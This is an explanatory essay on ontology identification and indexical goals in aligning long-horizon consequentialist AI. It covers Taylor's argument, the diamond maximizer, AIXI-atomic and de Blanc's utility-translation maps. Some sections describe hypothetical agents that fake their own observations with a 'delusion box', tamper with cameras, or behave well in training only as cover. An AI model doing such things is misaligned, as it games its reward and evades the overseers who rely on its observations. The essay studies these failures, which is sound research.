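# Ontology identification and indexical goals as obstacles to aligning long-horizon consequentialist AI

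## The claim and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the field that studies how to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Some of its hardest problems concern systems that could plan years ahead and act on those plans in the real world. Anyone who builds such a system has to give it a goal that refers to something in the system's own model of the world. This is difficult for two reasons. First, the system may not divide the world into the things people care about. *Ontology identification* is the task of making a goal refer to those things anyway. Second, many human goals are *indexical*, which means they refer to the person who holds them.

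Suppose someone tells an AI to make sure that Alice eats well for the next thirty years. To choose a plan, the AI has to predict how each option would turn out. For example, it might need to predict whether a grocery firm will still exist in ten years, or whether Alice will eat what the firm delivers. An agent's world model is the representation it uses to predict what will happen, including what its own actions will cause. Alice's world model contains meals, kitchens, friends and hunger. The AI's might contain the same things, or it might contain molecules and flows of nutrients, or regularities that no human language has a word for. An agent's ontology is the kinds of things, properties and relations from which it builds its world model.

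Prediction alone does not settle which future the AI should bring about. For that it needs a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A very simple one for this task counts the years, out of thirty, in which Alice eats well. Since the AI cannot be sure what its actions will cause, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

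EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. Suppose the AI is comparing two plans. A supply contract has a 90% chance of lasting all thirty years and a 10% chance of collapsing after ten, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28. Hiring a cook has a 60% chance of working for thirty years and a 40% chance of working for twenty, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. The AI signs the contract because it has the higher expected utility.

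All of these numbers depend on the rule the AI's model uses to count the years in which Alice eats well. If the rule requires only that enough nutrients enter Alice's body, a third plan is to confine her to a clinic and feed her through a tube. With a 99% chance of thirty full years and a 1% chance of none, that plan scores 29.7 and beats the other two. The AI's arithmetic is correct, but the rule doesn't match what whoever gave the instruction meant by eating well.

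An agent that works in this way, choosing actions by their predicted effects on the world over a long time, is a long-horizon consequentialist.

Alice's goal is that *I* have enough to eat, where "I" means Alice. This is an indexical goal, one whose content depends on who holds it, or where or when. If a programmer copied it word for word into the AI, it would become a goal about the AI's stomach, which doesn't exist. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *De dicto and de se reference matters for alignment*, attributes this to how "I" refers. Most names are labels that a thinker can look up to find what they stand for, whereas "I" refers directly to the agent whose effectors (hands, motors or whatever else carries out its actions) the thinker controls.

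### Taylor's argument

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor brought the two difficulties together in *A case for AI alignment being difficult* (2023). She describes the essay as a distillation of views she took mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the position that alignment is very hard, and to a lesser extent from Paul Christiano, who has proposed training AI systems with the help of predictions of human judgement. The relevant part begins with a proposal many people would think of first, giving the AI the goal of optimizing a human's utility function. Taylor grants that this would not preserve every value of every person, but thinks it would still achieve some degree of alignment because humans resemble one another. She then asks whether anyone could specify such a goal.

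Taylor discusses ontology first. Humans divide the world into entities and properties, and what they value is often some configuration of these, such as food on the table with friends around it. Taylor gives two reasons why an AI would use other concepts. First, humans are sometimes wrong about which concepts predict anything. Alice might want her food to be free of "toxins" in a sense that corresponds to no chemical property, and a model built for accurate prediction would not need her category. Second, the AI's mind has a different architecture, so it might divide the world differently even where the human concepts are sound. Taylor concedes that training on human data, as with large language models, could bring the two sets of concepts closer together. Where they differ, it is hard to say what the AI should aim at in its own world model to pursue the human's goal in the human's world model.

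The second, related problem is indexicality. Alice naturally wants a good amount of good food in her stomach, but Bob does not naturally want anything about Alice's stomach. To serve her goal, he has to relativize it, which means restating it so that he can pursue it on her behalf. He then gives the food to Alice instead of eating it himself, as his own version of the goal would have him do. Food is an easy case, but Bob needs a theory of mind, an understanding of what Alice thinks and wants, and he needs more of it when a goal depends more on the details of her mind, as aesthetic goals do. An AI that served a human would need a similar translation. Taylor thinks that nobody has worked out the theory of this translation in detail, and she compares what is missing to a "semantic theory of relativity".

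The two problems can occur separately. Alice and Bob are both human and share nearly every concept relevant to lunch, so Bob's difficulty has nothing to do with ontology. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on alignment, illustrates the ontology problem alone with the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which doesn't refer to any person. An AI looking after Alice faces both problems, since it has to find "eating well" in its model and interpret it from Alice's position rather than its own.

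### What Taylor means by human values and by alignment

Taylor assumes that the human brain contains one or more approximate expected utility maximizers, and she counts their utility functions as human values. She makes this assumption to explore one branch of the possibilities and admits that it may be problematic in some ways. She also assumes that the content of these utility functions depends significantly on human evolutionary history, so she does not expect an AI to arrive at the same values by itself.

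With that in place she can define alignment. The alignment of a utility function is the desirability, by human values, of the best possible world according to that utility function. In symbols, if w* is the world that the AI's utility function U_AI ranks highest, and U_H stands for human values, then

alignment of U_AI = U_H(w*)

The definition is strict because only the top of the AI's ranking counts. In Alice's case, imagine a world in which she cooks and eats with friends but has one bad year, so that the AI's function scores it at 29, and another in which the tube feeds her for all thirty years and the score is 30. Suppose that human values put the first world at 100 and the second at −50. If every other world scores below 30 on the AI's function, the function's alignment is −50, even if it and human values rank every other pair of worlds in the same order. This makes sense for an agent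 powerful enough to get near the top of its ranking, but the number is a poor guide to the behavior of a weak agent that chooses among a few ordinary options.

Some commenters rejected the essay's account of values. One argued that human values are mostly linguistic constructs, that language models already represent them very well, and that existing training methods align a model's output with them reasonably well. Taylor replied that predicting what humans would say about their values is a reasonable training objective, but that what people say is not what they want as agents. People falsify their preferences, and she thinks the optimizers inside the brain are harder to fake. Another commenter liked the essay but doubted its evolutionary premise, arguing that the data a human or artificial mind learns from shapes its goals far more than the essay allows.

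If human values are what people would say about them, then a model trained on human text has already seen them many times, in people's own words. If they are what some mechanism in the brain is optimizing for, then no dataset contains the right answers, and the AI has to infer a hidden cause from behaviour. Ontology identification is a problem even if Taylor's side is wrong. The commenter who regarded values as linguistic also remarked that almost any abstract goal, such as "maximise paperclips", is extremely hard to write down as a mathematical utility function, and concluded that an advanced AI would have to learn its utility function in terms of quantities inside its own model.

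### Where the pairing comes from, and how far the claim reaches

Taylor presents ontology and indexicality as problems with one proposal, making an AI optimize a human's utility function. She never says they are the two central obstacles to alignment. The same essay discusses several other difficulties, including that an agent may behave well in training only because compliance serves some other goal, and that general agents tend to subvert the constraints others put on them. The ranking comes from a reader, who commented that *if* these are "the two biggest problems" with aligning a highly capable long-horizon consequentialist, then another way forward would be to build AI assistants that are good at philosophy and have them help. The reader was probably Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and alignment, who has warned under his own name that AI could turn out to be worse at philosophy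 and long-horizon strategy than at other things. Taylor's reply discussed the usefulness of AI assistants but not the ranking.

The kind of system matters as well. A commenter asked Taylor what she meant by consequentialism, pointing out that an agent could choose its thoughts partly by their real-world consequences without being obviously dangerous. She answered that she meant something close to optimizing a utility function over *partial* configurations of the world, where the task determines how large the part is. Space exploration forces trade-offs over a large part of the world and a long time. Proving a hard theorem also takes a long time but involves perhaps no space at all. Seeing that Alice eats well for thirty years would come somewhere in between, with a long horizon and a fairly small region that nonetheless includes farms, firms and Alice's doctors. (Taylor also argues that hard,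 long problems tend to call for agents of this sort, which is a separate claim.)

Taylor applies this picture only to highly capable artificial general intelligence, which for her did not include the machine-learning systems of 2023 or the larger versions of them that she could foresee. In the comments, she said she saw little alignment problem for language models, because they approximate human agency and rely heavily on human concepts. She expected trouble later, when systems gain capability by modelling the world with better concepts than humans have. She was confident about the technology of the time partly because developers trained it by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning on fairly short tasks in environments that are easy to simulate. That reason would not apply to a system trained on long tasks in the real world, whatever its architecture, so her confidence would not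 automatically extend to it.

### Choosing a goal, stating it and instilling it

People who disagree about cases like Alice's often confuse three questions: what the goal should be, how to state it in terms of the AI's world model, and how to give the AI that goal.

Developers have to choose the AI's goal before any technical work, deciding, for example, whether it should serve Alice's health, her pleasure in food, or what she says she wants this week. They might avoid such questions by choosing a more modest goal. One commenter on Taylor's essay thought it highly unlikely that the first general AI would aim at human flourishing, and expected its makers to build a machine that does what they mean and checks with them when the stakes are high or the instruction is unclear. Taylor also allows that a system might be compatible with human values without sharing them, for instance by letting its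 operators shut it off, although she thinks this property is hard to specify too. Someone still has to state a modest goal, though that is probably easier. "Do what I mean" refers to a person and the contents of that person's mind, and it uses the indexical word "I".

Ontology identification and indexicality are both difficulties in stating a goal, and the usual objection to them is that a capable AI will understand what Alice wants. One commenter argued that any serious general AI must be able to grasp that different agents have different indexical needs. Taylor replied that the problem is specifying the goal, and that having a part of the AI that "knows" the answer does not by itself solve it. The commenter asked why the information should be hard to point to if the model has it, and suggested training the model on a task that necessarily involves human values and then specializing it.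 Taylor asked what task would reward a system for giving its *true* estimate of human values, when nobody has the correct answers to mark it against. She said that washing dishes without breaking them is easier because people can just tell whether the system has done it. Her reply is therefore stronger for goals that are hard to check, such as giving Alice a life she would endorse on reflection, than for goals that anyone can check, such as getting her dinner.

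Even if someone states the goal without error, the AI's planning still has to run on that statement. A participant in the discussion thread *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard compared to the second thing?* argued that an artificial superintelligence would, as a strong default, end up with preferences different from a human's, because getting a complex preference into such a system is hard. This claim is about instilling a goal, so stating the goal perfectly would not refute it. Instilling a goal successfully also does not make up for stating it badly, since an AI that firmly holds the nutrient-counting goal will choose the tube every time.

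*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) takes up the two tasks one after the other. Researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internals reliably. They would then look through the AI's internal concepts for one that makes a good alignment target, which is a way of stating the goal in the AI's own ontology. To instil that goal, they would "retarget the search", which means redirecting the AI's existing planning process towards that concept.

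## The ontology identification problem

Alice's thirty years of good meals are hard to state as a goal partly because nobody can say exactly what eating well is. We can see how much difficulty remains without that problem by considering a clearly defined goal, such as making diamond. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of writing a program that, on an impossibly large but finite computer, would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could.

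He defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (sharing electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in such bonds, measured as relativity requires. An early version of the definition mistakenly said "three" instead of "four", which a reader questioned. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours make graphite, so a successful maximizer built to that version would have turned the universe into graphite. The corrected definition is about as clear as a goal can be.

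Yudkowsky chose diamond because it is clearly defined. If even a goal about diamond is hard to specify, the complexity of human values can't be the whole reason that alignment is difficult. He also assumes unlimited computing power, so the difficulty can't be that the machine is too slow. In an easier "unreflective" version, nothing can affect the computer except through its inputs, and no other agent tries to predict what it will do. He thinks ontology identification is plausibly the main difficulty left in that version. Paul Christiano commented that the example was good to have at hand, but doubted it was much easier than the problems people really care about.

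### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Arbital separates two things that the programmer of a diamond maximizer may not know. With an *unknown substrate*, the programmer doesn't know what diamond ultimately consists of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something physicists haven't discovered. With an *unknown representation*, the programmer may know exactly what diamond is but not where the AI's world model represents it.

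Either problem can occur without the other. A physicist who has a complete theory of matter but can't read an AI's internal workings knows the substrate but not the representation. A programmer in 1900 who designed all of the AI's data structures by hand would know the representation but not the substrate. The idealized agent AIXI illustrates the physicist's difficulty, and a modified version of AIXI illustrates the programmer's.

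### Why nobody can find diamonds inside AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical description of a generally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs that take its actions as input and output predictions of its observations and rewards.

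AIXI starts with every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. As Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets it out, a program that is |q| bits long starts with the weight 2^(−|q|), and the probability of a history h of actions and observations is

ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|)

where the sum runs over every program that outputs the observations in h when it receives the actions in h. A program that makes a wrong prediction drops out. If two programs have predicted everything so far and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight. To choose an action, AIXI works out what each surviving program predicts for each possible plan, averages the predicted rewards by weight, and takes the first step of the best plan. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the sense in which this is optimal: AIXI may do badly in some particular environment, but no agent gets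 more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. No real computer could run AIXI. A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs below a fixed length and running time.

Suppose a programmer wants AIXI to maximize diamond instead of reward. The programs that have predicted best presumably contain some representation of the world, which may include diamonds. The programmer knows what a program's output means, because it has to match the data from AIXI's webcam, but nothing fixes the meaning of the computation that produces it. One program might track every atom in a table, while another might use a scheme that no human has ever thought of. A rule for counting diamonds would have to work on all of them.

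Arbital describes an extreme case in which a program might predict the webcam by simulating a large universe where a superintelligent civilization evolves, then giving that civilization a motive to predict the webcam's next bits. To calculate an amount of diamond from this program, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, read its thoughts and look for a concept that resembles diamond. Even then, the civilization might never have worked out how much diamond there is around AIXI.

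Two programs can output exactly the same predictions of webcam footage even though one models a diamond in a closed drawer and the other models the drawer as empty. Any rule that bases utility only on these outputs must give the two worlds the same utility.

More general versions of AIXI have the same limit. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's reward with a much wider class of utility functions, partly because alignment might require a utility function that the user can specify. These functions still assign a number to each history of actions and observations. A user could write one that assigns high values to histories that contain footage of diamonds. But to write one that depends on whether the diamond is in the drawer, the user would first need a way to infer the drawer's contents from the history, which is the original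 problem.

### Why pictures of diamonds are not enough

Arbital points out that if designers compromise by rewarding AIXI for seeing diamonds, it would do best by building a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. The reward depends on the webcam's images, and faking those is easier than rearranging the universe's carbon into diamonds.

Ring and Orseau turned this into a formal argument, which Hibbard reports. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, let 1 be the highest possible reward, and let r be the average reward the agent expects without using the box if the box exists. The agent can then expect a reward of at least P if it uses the box and at most r × P + (1 − P) if it doesn't. If r is 0.6 and P is 0.9, these bounds are 0.9 and 0.64. With the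 same r, using the box gives a higher expected reward whenever P is above about 0.71, and the agent can bring P close to 1 by exploring until it finds the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. They don't depend on how the agent makes its predictions, so they would still apply if it predicted better.

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world rather than from its observations. In his simplest example, the world has three changing yes-or-no variables. The agent can see two and has to infer the third, which is called a latent variable. It gets utility 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the right model. He proves that once it has, it leaves the delusion box alone, because faking its observations would make it lose track of the hidden variable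 and guess less accurately.

The example avoids the webcam problem, but it relies on a phrase that fits exactly one thing in the learned model. If the model had two hidden variables, or none, the phrase would not pick out a goal. Hibbard acknowledges this and distinguishes three situations. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, they can write the utility function directly in terms of the model. If the designer knows something about it, as with the physical world, the utility function can contain descriptions for the agent to match against its model, such as a person's name and photographs. If the designer knows nothing about it, no utility function of this kind is possible. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist for the physical world, but finding one that can identify diamonds inside an arbitrary program is the problem to be solved.

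### AIXI-atomic

In Arbital's example, the programmer of 1900 can avoid the unknown representation by deciding in advance what the AI's model will look like. The programmer knows about atoms but not about nuclei, and builds a model in which each atom is an entry with a type number, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. Carbon is type 6. The amount of diamond is then simply the number of type-6 entries whose lists contain exactly four type-6 entries.

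AIXI-atomic is a version of AIXI-tl whose hypotheses are all the simulated universes of classical atoms below some size, rather than all the programs below that size. Classical physics gets some everyday phenomena wrong. For example, it predicts that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. The simulations therefore include whatever extra rules they need to reproduce everything the programmer has observed. A universe of atoms also doesn't specify which part of it is the agent, so each simulated universe contains exactly one computer of unlimited power, and the agent knows how to translate simulated light falling on that computer's webcam into webcam data.

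When someone runs AIXI-atomic in the real universe, its hypotheses predict well at first. For each action, it considers all the atomic universes that fit its observations, calculates how much diamond would result in each, and averages those amounts, weighted by probability. It then picks the action with the highest average.

Then its observations begin to include results from nuclear and quantum experiments. Ordinary atomic universes predict these results badly, so they lose probability weight. A human chemist would conclude that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic can't, because no universe in its set of hypotheses contains a nucleus.

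A universe of classical atoms can still contain a computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what appears on the agent's webcam. The hypothesis that the agent lives in such a universe predicts every experiment correctly. It is the simplest remaining explanation that AIXI-atomic can consider, so it gets most of the probability, even though it looks absurd to a human.

The agent still counts type-6 atoms, but it now looks for them in the atomic universe that contains the giant computer. On this hypothesis, the carbon that humans can see exists only as a pattern in the computer's workings, so the agent doesn't count it. AIXI-atomic therefore chooses its actions for their effect on diamond outside the computer. It isn't clear what it would do in practice, but there is no reason to expect it to produce diamonds.

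The programmer wanted the AI to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and a bond is "really" a pair of shared electrons, and to keep counting diamonds by those definitions. *Utility rebinding* means redefining the terms of a utility function in this way so that it applies to a new world model. People find this easy for carbon because chemists have already done it. The open problem is to state a general rule that would give the sensible answer for a model nobody has seen yet. Arbital gave no candidate formula, although Peter de Blanc had published a proposal for simple models in 2011.

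### Why disbelief and indifference come to the same thing

AIXI-atomic seems to make a mistake about physics, but one could equally describe it as an agent with correct physics and odd values. To see why, divide the possible worlds into atomic worlds, C, and quantum worlds, Q. The expected utility of an action is then

EU(a) = P(C) × EU(a | C) + P(Q) × EU(a | Q)

where P(C) and P(Q) don't depend on the action, since nothing the agent does can change the laws of physics. If the agent gives quantum worlds zero probability, the second term disappears. Now take a different agent that believes in quantum worlds but gives all of them the same utility *k*, however much diamond they contain. Its second term is P(Q) × *k*, which is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. If the two agents also agree about how likely the various atomic worlds are relative to one another, they will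 always act alike.

Suppose both agents can either build a diamond factory or send a signal in the hope of influencing the world outside the computer. The factory would yield a billion tonnes of diamond in a quantum world and nothing in an atomic one. The signal has an expected yield of two grams in an atomic world. The agent that disbelieves in quantum worlds compares 0 grams with 2. The indifferent agent, which gives atomic worlds a one-in-a-million probability and has *k* set at zero, compares 0 grams with 0.000002, so both agents send the signal.

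Evidence can't correct AIXI-atomic, because no observation can raise a probability of zero. The programmer who chose which hypotheses the AI can consider also chose, perhaps without noticing, which worlds it can care about.

Programmers today could write quantum fields into the hypotheses, and the resulting agent wouldn't fail in this particular way. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may lie underneath them. Arbital concludes that a design should not rely on knowing the final physics, or that its makers should at least clearly mark this as an assumption on which safety depends. AIXI-atomic's hypotheses make the diamonds easy to find but can't express the true physics. AIXI's unrestricted programs can express it, so going back to them would remove the assumption, but nobody could find the diamonds in their unknown representation.

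### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

Suppose a diamond maximizer does identify atomic nuclei. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same chemical bonds and is a little heavier. Learning more physics would not settle whether it counts as carbon, and the programmer of 1900 never had an opinion about it. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 because it allows "any number of neutrons", but he could write that only because he already knew about neutrons.

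Arbital treats the question of what counts as a person as the same kind of question as the one about carbon-14, though far more depends on it. People mostly apply the word "person" to whole human beings. Once they describe minds in terms of parts, they find that some animals have some of those parts. A chimpanzee's brain is built much like a human's, but with a smaller frontal cortex. Chimpanzees can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but they have no recursive language (language in which phrases can nest inside other phrases without limit).

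An AI might have to restate "person" in terms of mental abilities. One definition requires reasoning and empathy, and another also requires recursive language. Both correctly classify a typical adult human, so the cases that the old word clearly covered don't show which to use. Chimpanzees are persons under only the first definition, and knowing every fact about them would not settle which definition to use. Choosing one, whether by hand or by an automatic rule, therefore involves a judgment about how much chimpanzees matter.

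This limits what a purely technical method of rebinding can do. Arbital suggests separating out the technical part, for instance by asking how an AI should redefine carbon if there were only one isotope, or how it could still identify at least the ordinary kind and refer doubtful cases to its programmers. Such referrals are also difficult, because "programmer" is itself a term in the AI's model. If the definition involves people made of carbon atoms, an AI that has just discovered quantum fields may not know whom to ask.

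A commenter in the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* was more hopeful, observing that people do communicate about concepts and eventually understand where someone else draws the line, often from very few examples. This is good evidence that an AI could learn a boundary that somebody has already drawn. It helps less with chimpanzees, since people have not agreed on where the boundary should go.

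### The problem can arise without new physics

The problem could arise even if the AI never overturns physics. The maximizers discussed so far have had unlimited computing power, but a real AI would not, so it would not model the world atom by atom. According to Arbital, it would probably use something like a map with several levels, representing wings when it designs an aeroplane, atoms when it does chemistry and nuclei when it does nuclear engineering. The AI would keep looking for more efficient ways to store and update this map, and any improvement could change how the map represents diamond.

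For example, suppose an AI lists every atom in a one-carat diamond, about 10^22 of them. It then discovers that it can predict just as well with far less memory by storing a single repeating block of eight atoms and the number of times the block repeats in each direction. A utility function that counts type-6 entries would now find at most eight. The AI is in an *ontological crisis*, meaning that its goal is no longer well defined after a change of world model, even though neither the diamond nor anyone's theory of what diamond is has changed. The function still returns a number, so the failure might go unnoticed.

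Programmers routinely make changes like this to ordinary software, but new fundamental theories of matter are rare. According to Arbital, the problem is therefore likely to appear long before an AI makes discoveries in physics. An AI looking after Alice could run into it just by finding a more compact way to model meals.

A commenter on the Arbital article objected that nobody would build an AI like this. The commenter argued that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example, which is so simple that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the AI's model, something everyone agrees would be a dead end for real goals. A more realistic AI would learn what "programmer" means from its perceptions, and the same process could teach it the word again under a new physical theory. The commenter still thought that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem,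 but found this a strange way to approach it.

The objection is strong against AIXI-atomic, whose problem comes entirely from a definition fixed in advance. It is weaker against the webcam problem. An AI that learns "diamond" from labelled pictures has to learn that the word refers to what *causes* the pictures, but a faked picture also has a cause. Learning the concept moves the difficulty from writing a definition to making sure the AI has learned the intended concept.

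### Pärnpuu's division

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for several problems that differ in difficulty and need different tools.

His largest group concerns *granularity*, where the new model describes the same things in more or less detail. In the easiest cases, a "bridge law" connects a term in the old model to one in the new model, as when physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules. *Multiple realizability*, where one higher-level category corresponds to many different lower-level arrangements, is harder. Two people in pain from the same burn may have different patterns of brain activity, so pain can't be identified with any single pattern. The hardest cases involve *incommensurability*, where the old concept has no direct counterpart in the new theory. Newton and Einstein both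 use the word "mass" but mean different things by it, and Pärnpuu thinks an AI would need some real understanding of both theories to transfer a goal from one to the other.

*Context dependence* covers a separate group of cases, in which the level of detail stays the same but the surroundings change. Pärnpuu imagines an AI that drives people to work because this helps the local economy. It then learns astrophysics, and the effect of one commute is practically zero compared with the whole universe. Here the AI should ignore the larger context. But a language program that has judged texts by their letters alone should take punctuation into account once it discovers it. The context can also be social. A gesture that is harmless in one country is an insult in another, and several societies once refused to count enslaved people as persons.

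The diamond case covers the granularity group fairly well. Pärnpuu uses the move from atoms to sub-atomic particles as an example of granularity. Redefining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons is close to a bridge law, and carbon-14 adds a mild form of multiple realizability, since more than one kind of nucleus behaves chemically as carbon. A deeper change in physics might leave no counterpart for "atom" or "bond", which would make the case one of incommensurability. The case hardly involves context. The maximizer's goal already extends to the whole universe, so learning that the universe is larger than expected gives it no reason to reconsider, and social customs don't affect which atoms are bonded to each other.

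The two accounts conflict over the chimpanzee. Arbital calls it exactly analogous to carbon-14, whereas Pärnpuu discusses the personhood of other primates under social context, because what counts as a person depends on how people speak and behave and has changed over time. Both descriptions seem right but incomplete. Breaking a mind into parts does raise a question about granularity, but people may answer it differently in a century, and a definition of carbon doesn't depend on that kind of change. Pärnpuu says that most real cases mix several of his groups, and he leaves open whether one theory could eventually cover them all. If he is right about the mixture, a method that works for diamonds would solve only part of the problem for a goal like Alice's, because what counts as eating well depends on custom as well as chemistry.

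## Carrying a utility function from one world model to another

An AI that replaces its world model with a better one needs a rule for restating its old goal in the new model, but the usual definition of an agent doesn't include one. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives an agent a single world model, a set Z of states the world might be in, and a utility function over the paths the world can take through those states. Observations change how probable the agent thinks each state is, but they don't change Z. An agent whose Z contains only arrangements of classical atoms, like AIXI-atomic, therefore can't consider any other kind of state.

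The rule de Blanc proposed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) works for very simple models. His motivating example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is easy to state. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc wants programmers to write the utility function for one model they understand and have a procedure translate it to every other model before anyone turns the agent on.

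### De Blanc's maps between models

For simplicity, de Blanc considers just two models, an old one and a new one, each with a finite number of hidden states. At every step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action *x*, a table T^x gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models must have the same actions and the same possible readings.

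The translation uses a map φ, which takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. If U_0 is the old utility function, a new state *j* gets the utility

U_1(j) = Σ φ(i | j) × U_0(i)

where *i* runs over the old states. In words, the new state gets the average of the old utilities, weighted by how strongly the map connects it to each old state.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. It should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and nearly exactly if their structures are nearly the same. To measure this, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one, which need not exactly undo φ despite its name. He then requires each model to simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, φ translates the current state into the old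 model, the old model's table for that action gives a result, and φ⁻¹ translates that result back. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models' sensor readings should also agree.

"Close" here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p × log(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is large when Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. De Blanc adds up the divergences over all states and chooses the two maps that minimize

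Σ_x D(T_1^x ‖ φ⁻¹ T_0^x φ) + D(A_1 ‖ A_0 φ) + Σ_x D(T_0^x ‖ φ T_1^x φ⁻¹) + D(A_0 ‖ A_1 φ⁻¹)

where 0 marks the old model's tables, 1 marks the new model's, and each product reads from right to left. The two sums over actions compare predictions about states, and the other two terms compare predictions about sensor readings. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which would treat a sensor reading as if it were a state. The version here follows his description in words.)

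De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. Over ten runs it got stuck in several different local minima, and he reports the best result. In that result, the two ends of the new corridor map to the two ends of the old one. The second and fourth squares map to the old second and third, and the middle square maps to those same two with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

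De Blanc remarks that translating a state there and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but an agent that starts in the new middle square returns to it with probability only 0.276. The goal was also easy, because the agent's sensor reports directly when it is at the right end. If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give the fourth of the five squares a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, and it is much less clear that anyone would want those utilities.

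De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors or motors. He also asks whether one could assign utilities to only some states of a single large model and have the agent generalize to the rest, and he suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

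### Two maps that predict equally well

Suppose the old model describes a room as either warm, with utility 1, or cold, with utility 0, while the new model describes it as 25, 15 or 5 degrees. If φ maps 25 degrees to warm, 5 degrees to cold, and 15 degrees to each with probability 0.5, then averaging the old utilities gives 1 for 25 degrees, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for 15 degrees, and 0 for 5 degrees.

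The agent has two options. A mild heater would bring the room to 15 degrees for certain, for an expected utility of 0.5. An unreliable boiler has a 60% chance of bringing it to 25 degrees and a 40% chance of leaving it at 5, for an expected utility of 0.6, so the agent chooses the boiler. But the 0.5 in the map only measures how well "warm" and "cold" stand in for 15 degrees when the agent makes predictions. The method reuses that number as a measure of how good 15 degrees is, and someone who finds 15 degrees comfortable would rate it higher than 0.5.

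The numbers in the map might not be the only ones that fit. Suppose the agent had just one heater, with two settings, when it adopted its new model. High always brings the room to 25 degrees and Low always brings it to 5. The old model predicts that High makes the room warm and Low makes it cold. The agent has no thermometer, and its sensor readings don't depend on the temperature.

Now take two maps that differ only in whether 15 degrees counts as warm or cold. In both, let φ⁻¹ take warm to 25 degrees and cold to 5. From any state of the room, translating into the old model, applying High and translating back gives 25 degrees, as the new model predicts. Low correctly gives 5 degrees. The predictions in the other direction are also perfect, so de Blanc's total is zero, its minimum, for both maps. It is also zero for the map that splits 15 degrees. Neither setting ever produces 15 degrees,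 so how a map translates it doesn't affect any prediction.

Then someone installs the mild heater and the boiler, and the maps disagree about which to use:

| | 15° counts as warm | 15° is split equally | 15° counts as cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild heater (15° for certain) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Boiler (60% 25°, 40% 5°) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The agent chooses | mild heater | boiler | boiler |

The two options are new, whereas de Blanc assumes a fixed set of actions. But finding new options is a large part of what makes a better world model useful, and the goal can become ambiguous even when the actions are fixed. Suppose the old model has the states warm and cold, the new one has states 1 and 2, and the sensor readings are the same in all of them. One button swaps the two states, and waiting leaves them unchanged. Matching state 1 with either warm or cold gives perfect predictions. If the goal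 is a warm room and the agent believes the room is in state 1, it should wait under the first match and press the button under the second. Renaming state 1 "25 degrees" would not help, because de Blanc's method deliberately ignores labels.

A sensor that reacts to temperature would break both ties, but the status of 15 degrees would then depend on how the sensor behaves at that temperature, not on how people feel about it. There might be no such sensor for a diamond in a closed drawer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how the webcam problem would arise in machine learning, where a search for actions that lead to good-looking footage could find ones that tamper with the cameras.

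Suppose that the right translation depends on human values, and that a procedure could find it using a small set of human answers to factual questions. A participant in the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* asked where the information about values would then come from. Another participant replied that it came from assuming that a true boundary exists. In the heater example, that assumption implies that 15 degrees is either warm or cold, but the agent would still have to find out which.

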